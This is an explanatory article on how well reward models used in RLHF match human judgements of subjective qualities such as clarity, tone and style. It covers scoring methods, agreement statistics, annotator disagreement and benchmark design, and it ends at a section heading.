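# Agreement between reward models and human judgements on subjective qualities

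## Reward models and what it means for them to agree with people

A reward model is a neural network that developers train to score a language model's answers as people would. Developers then use its scores to train the language model, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learns from people's comparisons of a limited number of answers, then scores the much larger number that the language model writes during training, which no person reads. Where its scores differ from people's judgements, the finished assistant's answers can reflect the difference.

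Researchers mostly compare reward models on questions with a settled answer, such as whether a calculation is right or whether an assistant should have refused a dangerous request. People who read an answer also care whether it is clear, whether its tone suits the occasion and, if it is a story or poem, whether it is good. These qualities are subjective, meaning that two competent readers can disagree about them without either being wrong. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers on learning from human feedback and concluded that it was still unclear how to collect and use such feedback well, especially for highly subjective preferences.

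### From comparisons to scores

OpenAI's InstructGPT models are a convenient example because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) documents each step of their training. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers. They first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. The labellers then ranked between four and nine answers to each further prompt. Each ranking yields preference pairs, which consist of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

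To turn such pairs into scores, developers rely on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that a person prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the prediction is that A wins 73% of comparisons. Training compares this prediction with what the labeller did, through the loss

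loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the labeller chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller chose B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. Each label for A widens the gap in proportion to the prediction's error, 0.27, and each label for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. With 73 labels for A and 27 for B, these changes cancel, since 73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73, and the gap stays at 1. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, states the general result that minimising the loss brings the predicted win probabilities into line with the win rates in the human data.

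On matters of taste, a gap of 1 between two reward scores corresponds to a 73 to 27 split among labels, but it doesn't measure how strongly anyone felt. The same gap could arise because 73% of readers always want the formal version or because every reader wants it 73% of the time.

Only the difference between two answers' scores matters. Adding 10 to both doesn't change the model's prediction of which answer people will prefer, so OpenAI shifted its reward model's scores to make the labellers' own written answers average zero. A single score per answer also cannot represent circular preferences, in which people favour A over B, B over C, and C over A. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, preferences can be circular when the choices are complex, and they also break the assumptions behind a scalar reward by drifting during and after labelling and by depending on context and framing.

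### Kinds of reward model and their uses

A scalar reward model reads a prompt and one answer and outputs one number. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single value. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the value at the answer's final token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and discards the values at all earlier tokens. Some papers call this design a sequence classifier, and others call it a discriminative reward model.

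A generative reward model gives its verdict as text, often after writing out its reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which works with human-written stories, compares a version that outputs only the letter A or B with one that writes a reasoning trace first. Written reasons give developers something to inspect, though they may not be what determined the verdict. *SHE* (2025), a study of search relevance in online shopping, reports that its developers tried both generative and scalar models and could not identify the reasons behind the scalar model's scores. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that is prompted to compare answers, rather than trained to do so. Many papers count LLM judges as generative reward models, which makes some published comparisons hard to interpret.

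In RLHF the language model under training, the policy model, writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes high-scoring answers more probable. For InstructGPT this stage used 31,000 prompts without any human labels. Developers do not maximise the raw score, however. They maximise

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

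where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy model's probability of writing it, and π_ref the probability under the model from before this stage. The subtracted term grows as the policy model drifts from its starting point, and β sets how much drift costs. The penalty keeps the policy model near the kind of answer on which the reward model learned to score, and it limits overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while real human preference falls.

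A verdict of "A" does not fit that formula, so generative reward models need a different approach. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* uses the verdicts in a training method that takes pairs instead of scores. *RRC* (2026) builds a numerical reward from rankings, using a set of anchor answers for comparison.

The method that takes pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), and it gives rise to a further kind of reward model, the implicit one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective above and asked which policy model maximises it. The solution is

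π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the score of one answer from the score of another, and the Bradley-Terry model needs nothing but that difference. Developers can therefore put β log(π/π_ref) into the loss in place of a score and train the language model on preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model.

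After training, the same expression lets the language model score answers. If β = 0.1 and training made answer A twenty times as probable as before and answer B half as probable, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × log 20 ≈ 0.30 for A and 0.1 × log 0.5 ≈ −0.07 for B. The predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is then sigmoid(0.37), or about 59%.

Reward models can also be used without training the language model. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) generated 16 answers to each prompt and kept the top one. The choice depends only on which answer scores highest, so doubling every score would not change it. In RLHF with β fixed, doubling every score would double the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. Two reward models can therefore agree with people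 on the order of every pair and still train different assistants.

### Correctness, safety and subjective quality

Each row below has two answers to the prompt "There is limescale in my kettle. How do I get rid of it?" The two answers differ in only one way.

| What differs | One answer | The other answer | What settles the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Fill the kettle with equal parts of white vinegar and water, leave it for an hour, then rinse it. | Fill the kettle with equal parts of sugar and water, leave it for an hour, then rinse it. | Trying both on a scaled kettle |
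| Safety | Unplug the kettle, soak it in vinegar and water, then scrub the inside with a wet brush. | Keep the kettle plugged in, soak it in vinegar and water, then scrub the inside with a wet brush. | The risk of an electric shock |
| Formality (a subjective quality) | Fill the kettle with equal parts of white vinegar and water, leave it for an hour, then rinse it. | Slosh in half vinegar, half water, give it an hour, rinse it out and you're sorted. | Readers' preferences, and the occasion |

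Whether a claim is factually correct doesn't depend on readers' opinions. Sugar does not dissolve limescale, even if readers like an answer that says it does. Safety is less clear-cut because people disagree about how cautious an answer should be, but a developer can still write a rule and check answers against it. Many safety benchmarks test whether an assistant should answer or refuse a request that could serve a harmful purpose, which is a different decision from the one in the table.

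The formality pair has no such check. Both answers describe the same method, which works and carries the same risk in either version. Most readers would presumably prefer the formal version for a hotel's staff handbook and the other for a text message to a flatmate. Zhou and Li (2026) build test cases on this idea in *RMGAP*. In one about the definition of armed robbery, a terse, highly formal answer fits a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one fits a safety workshop for teenagers. When the prompt doesn't specify the occasion, the only evidence about which answer is better is what people choose, and they may disagree.

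Subjective quality also differs from equivalence. Malik and colleagues include prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where "red" and "green" are equally good and a reward model should not strongly favour either. Readers of the two formality answers usually prefer one, and those preferences are part of what a reward model is meant to learn.

Benchmark designers have a practical reason to stay with the first two rows. Malik and colleagues chose tests of accuracy because preference labels carry subjectivity into whatever developers then optimise. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected checkable answers to mathematics, coding and similar problems, as well as votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. They scored the two kinds of label separately. But each vote is an overall verdict,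 and a user may have cast it for correctness, tone or both.

### Why one score cannot name the quality that earned it

Suppose a reward model scores a formal answer at 1.4 and a casual one at 0.9, and the formal answer is also a little clearer. The model could be adding 0.5 for formality and nothing for clarity, or adding 0.8 for clarity and subtracting 0.3 for formality. Both produce the same gap of 0.5, so the gap alone doesn't show how much each quality affects the score, or even whether formality raises or lowers it. Real answers differ in far more than two ways, which makes these effects even harder to separate.

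The labels used to train reward models also combine several qualities into one judgement. The RLHF Book describes preferences in RLHF as "multidimensional, squashed into one number". InstructGPT's labellers, for example, weighed helpfulness, truthfulness and possible harm together in a single ranking. When these conflicted, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first for the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations, so the same two answers could be ranked in opposite orders. The labellers also recorded some properties separately, including invented facts, sexual or violent content, and failure to follow the task, but not clarity, formality or warmth.

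A reward model can match people's overall choices while relying on different qualities than they do. If the clearer answers in its training pairs also happened to be longer, a preference for length would fit the labels about as well as a preference for clarity. The two would favour different answers only in pairs where the clearer answer is shorter. A researcher can build such pairs, or can instruct the reward model to judge a particular quality and check whether its choices change accordingly.

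### Measures of agreement

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. *RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, uses this measure on items that each contain a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Random guessing gives an expected accuracy of 50%. Frick and colleagues exclude pairs that human voters rated as ties, which removes many of the cases where people see little difference. Because people disagree, 100% is often unattainable. If 70% of readers favour one answer in every pair and each label comes from one randomly chosen reader, no reward model can have an expected accuracy above 70%.

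Best-of-N accuracy counts a success only when the right answer outscores all the others. It is stricter than pairwise accuracy because a single wrong answer with too high a score is enough for a failure. With four answers, one of them right, guessing yields 25%. This is higher than the 12.5% chance of winning three independent fair coin tosses because a high score for the right answer helps it in all three comparisons.

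Correlation between rankings measures agreement on the order of language models rather than on single answers. Frick and colleagues took answers from 20 language models, ranked the models once by users' votes and once by each reward model's scores, and compared the two rankings. *ODIN* (2024) gives the usual formulas. Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Kendall's is the number of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If people rank four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and the reward model swaps the top two, Spearman's correlation is 0.8 and Kendall's is 4/6, or about 0.67. Rankings average over hundreds of answers, so errors on single answers can cancel out, and a reward model that orders language models just as people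 do may still predict poorly which of two paragraphs a reader would like better.

All of these figures come from a finite set of items, and another set would have given slightly different ones. For an accuracy p on n independent pairs, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

sqrt( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95% margin of 1.96 times that. An accuracy of 75% on 487 pairs has a standard error of 1.96 points and a margin of about 3.8 points, so the plausible range runs from roughly 71% to 79%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

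Comparing two reward models needs a separate calculation. Suppose one scores 75% and the other 79% on 487 pairs each. If the pairs are different, the margin of error on the difference is about 5.3 points, so the 4-point gap could be chance. If both models scored the same pairs, they will tend to get the same ones wrong, and the variation due to those harder pairs cancels out of the difference. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the margin shrinks to about 3.7 points, just under the gap. For this reason, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out, one error bar per model on a leaderboard cannot in general serve for every comparison.

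The formula gives too small a standard error when pairs come in groups. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers share a prompt and a labeller, so they hold much less information than 36 unrelated pairs. Miller found that on one reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. No version of the formula accounts for the choice of labellers either, so a narrow margin of error around agreement with 40 contractors doesn't show how much other people would agree with the model.

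### The question

When two answers are equally correct and safe, and people prefer one for its clarity, tone or literary quality, does a reward model score that answer higher, and is that quality the reason?

Several kinds of evidence help show how well reward models agree with people on subjective qualities. Studies of how much people agree with one another indicate the highest agreement a reward model could reach. There are many benchmarks of correctness and safety, which are useful to the extent that their scores predict agreement on taste. Pairs of texts labelled by people test agreement on taste directly, though the two texts usually differ in many ways at once. Controlled rewrites change one quality and keep the others as constant as possible. Other tests state the desired quality in the prompt or as a separate criterion. Training experiments and deployed systems show what happens to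 a reward model's preferences once a language model has learned to satisfy them.

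## How far people agree with one another on clarity, tone and style

How closely a reward model can match people's choices depends on how often people agree with one another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labellers who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A separate group, who supplied no training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. In an earlier project on summaries, the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

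Choosing annotators carefully doesn't remove disagreement. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well language models follow instructions, recruited native English speakers with university degrees and approval ratings above 99% on earlier jobs. Four of them judged each pair of answers. On average, an annotator's choice matched the others' 67.0% of the time, and the rate ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

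These are all overall judgements. Researchers need separate ratings for each quality to find out whether people disagree more about clarity or tone than about correctness.

### Agreement attribute by attribute

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) published ratings of about 21,000 answers in *HelpSteer2*. Roughly 1,000 annotators in the United States scored the answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and two more joined when the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness.

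The usual measure of agreement for such scores is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches that two people would produce by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share expected if each annotator's scores were shuffled at random among the items. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Suppose two annotators each call 50 of 100 answers clear, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Then p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.8. If each had called 90 of the 100 clear, p_e would be 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the same 90 agreements would give a kappa of 0.44.

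Wang and colleagues use a version for graded scores, quadratic weighted kappa:

κ_w = 1 − (mean squared gap between two annotators' scores) / (mean squared gap expected by chance)

Squaring makes a 4-point disagreement count sixteen times as much as a 1-point one. The table shows this kappa at three stages of the project, followed by the spread of the released scores and their correlation with helpfulness.

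| Attribute | First collection | After better guidelines and checks | Released data | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

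Coherence, the closest of the five attributes to clarity, starts with the lowest kappa, and all three stylistic attributes stay well below helpfulness and correctness throughout. The gap is somewhat exaggerated in the released data because, in the last step, the researchers dropped answers whose helpfulness ratings were more than 2 points apart but applied no such rule to the other attributes. That step raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, whose scores nearly duplicate helpfulness, but by only 0.012 for verbosity. However, the stylistic attributes also had lower kappas in the first collection, before this filter was applied.

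The spread of the scores matters more. The mean squared gap expected by chance is about twice the variance of the scores, so the typical gap between two annotators can be estimated from kappa and the variance. That gap is about 0.8 of a point for helpfulness and 0.7 for coherence, complexity and verbosity. If the published standard deviations describe averages over several annotators, these figures all rise to roughly 0.9. In points, annotators were about as close on coherence as on helpfulness. But the average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, so most answers were about equally coherent, and even small disagreements were large relative to the differences between answers.

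So the stylistic ratings are less reliable for telling these answers apart, which is what a reward model has to learn from them. The same annotators would probably reach a higher kappa on a set that mixed clear answers with garbled ones, so the ratings don't show that people have very different ideas of coherence.

The complexity and verbosity scores also record how complex or wordy an answer is, not whether the annotator liked it that way. Two people can agree that an answer is long and still disagree about whether it is too long. None of the five attributes covers warmth, formality or literary quality.

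### Why annotators choose differently

Annotators might disagree because some are careless, or because they want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the reasons in two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. They included annotations that HelpSteer2's makers had filtered out. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four annotators for each pair. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's were diverging.

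The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes. A pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format (lists, headings, paragraphs) | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Refusals make up most of the remaining causes of disagreement, mainly in MultiPref. In one verbosity case, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. In a case of aesthetic taste, a user asks for a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and both answers imitate the poem competently.

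Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. The share they give for each cause is rough, because they built their list of causes on 100 pairs from each dataset and checked it on 50 more. They also inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators, and their labels agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6. But verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets, by a margin that is hard to attribute to the coding, and mistakes account for a minority of cases in each.

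Developers who combine annotators' labels by majority vote discard their disagreements. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models and examined the gap between the scores given to the two answers in each pair, which ought to shrink when people are divided. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called ties, a model trained on majority labels still gave its preferred answer a 66% chance of winning, on average, compared with 79% on pairs where annotators agreed. A small gap was also no better than guessing at identifying pairs on which annotators disagreed, with an AUROC of 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, where guessing scores 0.5. Training on every individual label instead of the majority didn't help.

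A different design did better. It predicts both an average score for each answer and how widely people's opinions of that answer vary. It identified diverging pairs with an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted people's choices as accurately as the ordinary models. These AUROCs are modest, but they count against the idea that disagreement is random noise, since no model could predict random slips from the text of the answers. Answers that are hard to check could produce some of this pattern.

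### The agreement ceiling

Suppose a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the benchmark's label comes from one person chosen at random. A reward model that picks A is right with probability p, and one that picks B is right with probability 1 − p. The best it can do is side with the majority, which gives

best accuracy on the pair = max(p, 1 − p)

The agreement ceiling for a whole benchmark is the mean of this quantity over its pairs. Two people chosen at random agree if both prefer A or both prefer B:

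probability that two people agree = p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose 90% of people prefer one answer in half of a benchmark's pairs, and 60% do in the other half. Two randomly chosen people would agree on 82% of the pairs in the first half and 52% in the second, or 67% overall. A perfect scorer, which always picks the more popular answer, would match 90% and 60% of individual votes, or 75% overall. It would agree with a randomly chosen person more often than another person would, because any one person is sometimes in the minority.

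If the benchmark's makers collect three votes per pair and use the majority as the label, the more popular answer wins with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 97.2% for the lopsided pairs and 64.8% for the close ones. The ceiling rises to 81%. If they instead keep only the pairs on which all three voters agree, 73% of the lopsided pairs and 28% of the close ones remain, and the perfect scorer is right on about 94% of these.

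| Labelling rule | Pairs kept | Perfect scorer | Scorer that guesses on close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | All | 75% | 70% |
| Majority of three votes | All | 81% | 74% |
| Three votes, unanimous only | About half | 94% | 86% |

Only the labelling rule differs between rows; the people, answers and scorers stay the same. Changing the rule shifts the perfect scorer's result by 19 points, so a reward model with 86% on one benchmark may be no better than a model with 70% on another. Strict filtering can also make a model look better than it is. The scorer in the last column cannot tell which answer is better in close pairs, but it reaches 86% because few of those pairs remain after filtering.

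For NVIDIA's follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) had three to five annotators compare the two answers to each prompt on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction. The raw preferences had a weighted kappa of 0.489. The researchers then kept the three most similar judgements per pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were too far apart. For example, four judgements of −3, −1, 2 and 3 become −1, 2 and 3, which still span 4 points, so the pair is dropped. Kappa rose to 0.843, then to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, although no annotator had revised a judgement.

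Filtering out pairs on which annotators disagree makes sense for training, where contradictory labels can interfere with learning. But if Zhang and colleagues are right about the causes of disagreement, these are largely pairs whose answers differ in length, format and style, so a benchmark of taste that drops them loses much of the subjective material it might have measured.

Few datasets reveal p for each pair, but an agreement rate is enough to put limits on the ceiling. Call the rate a. The ceiling is never lower than a, because p² + (1 − p)² is never greater than max(p, 1 − p). It is highest when every pair divides people equally, and solving the agreement formula for p then gives

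highest possible ceiling = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which puts the ceiling on a model's accuracy between 72.6% and 83.6%, provided that every comparison has a winner. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of held-out labellers with 69.6%. The second figure could be anywhere from 3 to 14 points below the ceiling, so a model that matches the human agreement rate may still have more to learn. In *HREF*, one setup with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge agreed with the annotators 67.4% of the time, slightly more than the annotators agreed with one another (67.0%), but a better judge might still have scored considerably higher.

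The share p also depends on how researchers ask the question. Wang and colleagues offered no "equally good" option because they wanted annotators to look harder at small differences. In 45.5% of the pairs whose two answers had equal helpfulness scores, annotators still consistently favoured one answer. They also preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger language models may have written more of the second answers, or people may favour what they read last, in which case part of p reflects the order of the answers rather than their text.

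### How many raters an item needs

Someone with a fixed budget can collect one label on each of many items or many labels on each of a few. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare this to judging a restaurant, where 1,000 people could each try one meal or 20 people could all try the same 50 meals. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, simulated this choice in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted statistical distributions to existing human labels for toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. From each distribution they drew a set of human labels and the outputs of two imaginary models. Model A's outputs followed the same distribution as the human labels, and model B's had added noise. Because A was better by construction, the researchers could work out how many labels a test needed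 to detect the difference.

The number of labels needed, and the best number per item, depended on the measure. For accuracy against the majority label, the toxicity data needed 2,500 labels, and one label per comment worked best. For total variation, which compares the full spread of a model's answers with the full spread of people's, 1,000 labels were enough, and 120 per comment worked best. The safety data followed the same pattern. Accuracy needed 1,000 labels at one per conversation, and total variation needed 500 at 80 per conversation.

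Korn and Welty mainly advise that the customary one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten. But for pairwise accuracy, the usual measure for reward models, the simulation mostly supports collecting more pairs with fewer votes on each. If a benchmark has only one vote per pair, nobody can tell how divided people were, so nobody can work out the highest accuracy a model could be expected to reach. Collecting a second vote on a random sample of pairs would at least show how often people agree.

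Pandita and colleagues did not check their simulation against newly collected labels because, they say, their budget didn't allow it, and none of their data concern clarity or tone. Their simulated models also gave several varying outputs per item, whereas a scalar reward model gives each answer one fixed score. Other simulations in the same line of work support using even more votes. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than fewer responses on more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each person bringing the same habits to the many items they rate. With one error measure, this raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on the safety data and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data.

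A researcher who wants to know how good a particular text is, as readers see it on average, faces a different calculation. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of creative drawing, uses the Spearman-Brown formula. If two people's ratings of the same item correlate at ρ, the average of k ratings has reliability

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which is the correlation to expect with the average of another k people. In an earlier collection of 11,075 drawings, single ratings of creativity correlated at only 0.39, but an average of eight ratings had a reliability of 0.84. To reach 0.75, one needs at least 3(1 − ρ)/ρ raters, which comes to five for those drawings. Putting HelpSteer2's first-collection kappas in place of ρ, which is a fair approximation, gives four raters for helpfulness, six for verbosity, eight for complexity and fifteen for coherence.

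HelpSteer2 used three to five raters per answer. Even a very reliable average rating measures only what readers think as a group, and doesn't make the next reader any more likely to share that opinion.

### What sways a vote

Chatbot Arena collects votes without trained annotators or written guidelines. As *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, visitors ask questions of their own, and the site reveals which two language models answered only after the vote. The site ranks the models with a Bradley-Terry regression in which each model, rather than each answer, has a strength β. In August 2024 its operators introduced "style control", which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. They added the differences in style between the two answers to the regression:

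P(A wins) = sigmoid( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

The four z terms cover length in tokens and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Each is a normalised version of (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), where f is the length or count for one answer. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so 20 extra tokens matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates the γ values and the strengths together from the votes.

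| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When the regression includes all four features, one unit of extra length on the normalised scale raises an answer's chance of beating an equally strong rival from 50% to about 56%, while one unit of extra lists raises it to just under 51%. Formatting looks much more influential when the regression leaves out length, because longer answers tend to contain more formatting. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th place, Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

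*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025 by LMArena (now called Arena), extended the method to emoji and tone. A language model sorted answers into five classes from very negative to very positive. Length still had a coefficient of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for very positive tone, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative. Emoji had almost no effect. The raw win rates show larger differences, with very positive answers beating neutral ones 64% of the time, but they don't adjust for which models write cheerfully. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of cases. Arena suggests that this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants a harsh tone.

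People disagree about whether to call any of this bias. One argument is that readers mistake length and tidy formatting for thoroughness, and that a leaderboard without controls rewards developers for padding. Another is that a well-organised answer is easier to use, and that people who vote for it are reporting a real benefit. LMSYS cites research on human bias towards "pretty" answers, but it also writes that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it", and concedes that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking from 2025 that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Loading time is easier to classify as a confounder than length, because it isn't a property of the text.

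A positive γ means only that longer answers won more often than the models' strengths would predict, so the regression can't show whether voters preferred the length itself. LMSYS acknowledges that some unmeasured quality could produce both the length and the votes. For example, an answer to a reasoning problem may be longer because it shows its working. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials in which researchers would deliberately vary length or formatting.

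Removing the whole effect of style would be a mistake when measuring taste, because part of that effect is what readers were judging. But if it is left in, any collection of Arena votes, including the 10,794 subjective ones that a later analysis examined, mixes a preference for good prose with a preference for longer answers. A single coefficient also doesn't describe everyone. Verbosity was the most common source of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' samples, so the length coefficient of 0.249 is probably a balance between people who want longer answers and people who want shorter ones, and a reward model that learned it exactly could still suit neither group. For this reason, some newer tests score reward models against the tastes of individual users.

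## Correctness and safety benchmarks, and how far their scores carry over

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on correctness and safety benchmarks. These scores would also be useful for choosing a model to judge tone and style if the models that score well agreed with people about those qualities. Researchers can test this by comparing the same models' judgements with people's votes.

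### How the benchmarks label their pairs

RewardBench, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has 2,985 prompts covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Frick and colleagues report that many of its answer pairs come from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two older tests of chat assistants, and that people checked the labels by hand. Other pairs compare working code with buggy code, or concern whether an assistant should refuse a request. The difficult chat pairs come mainly from LLMBar, whose rejected answers read well but miss what the prompt asked for.

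Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) object in *RM-Bench* that benchmarks of this type often take the chosen answer from a stronger language model and the rejected one from a weaker model. A reward model could then score well by recognising how stronger models write. RewardBench also leaves little room for higher scores, since the best published score had reached 97.8% by July 2025.

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unused questions from real users. In five of its six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in their ranking.

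| Domain | Prompts | Fault in the rejected answers | Source of the label | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | Two language models that must agree | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Breaking a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Wrong result | Majority vote among generated answers, then a manual check | 77.6% |
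| Safety | 450 | Complying when the assistant should refuse, or the reverse | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then a manual check | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | Off-topic or unresponsive | The way the answer was produced | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | Incorrect, set against several equally correct answers | Manual check | 81.2% |

The prompts in Focus include requests for written pieces, but the researchers produced the rejected answers by having a language model answer a slightly altered prompt. A score of 98.4% means that the reward model nearly always scores an answer to the original prompt above an answer to a different one. It could do that without being able to identify the better written of two on-topic answers.

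The Ties score depends partly on whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers. This favours reward models that give all correct answers similar scores, which is appropriate when a question asks for a colour of the rainbow but not when the answers are explanations that differ in clarity.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) consists of 350 pairs of answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The researchers had GPT-4o answer each difficult question several times and kept the questions that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. They paired a right answer with a wrong one, and an automatic checker and a second language model had to agree on which answer was right. Because one model wrote both answers, they tend to be similar in style, so preferring one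 style to another does little to raise a reward model's score.

Tan and colleagues justify this design by ranking three priorities. An answer should first follow the instructions, then be correct, and style should matter only between answers that are equal on both. If the question is what the capital of Spain is, "Barcelona" is a better answer than "1+1=2" because it at least attempts the question, and "Madrid" is better than both, however plainly it is worded. JudgeBench tests correctness but not style.

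LLM judges are also scored more strictly than scalar reward models. A judge sees each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and fails the pair if its two verdicts conflict. A judge that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25%, while a scalar model that guessed would score 50%. With 350 pairs, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 4 points, and for the 42 coding pairs alone the margin is about 12.

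These benchmarks are still used. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests LLM judges on RewardBench 2, excluding its Ties prompts. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes JudgeBench as a test of objective correctness rather than subjective preference.

### Style as a distraction in RM-Bench

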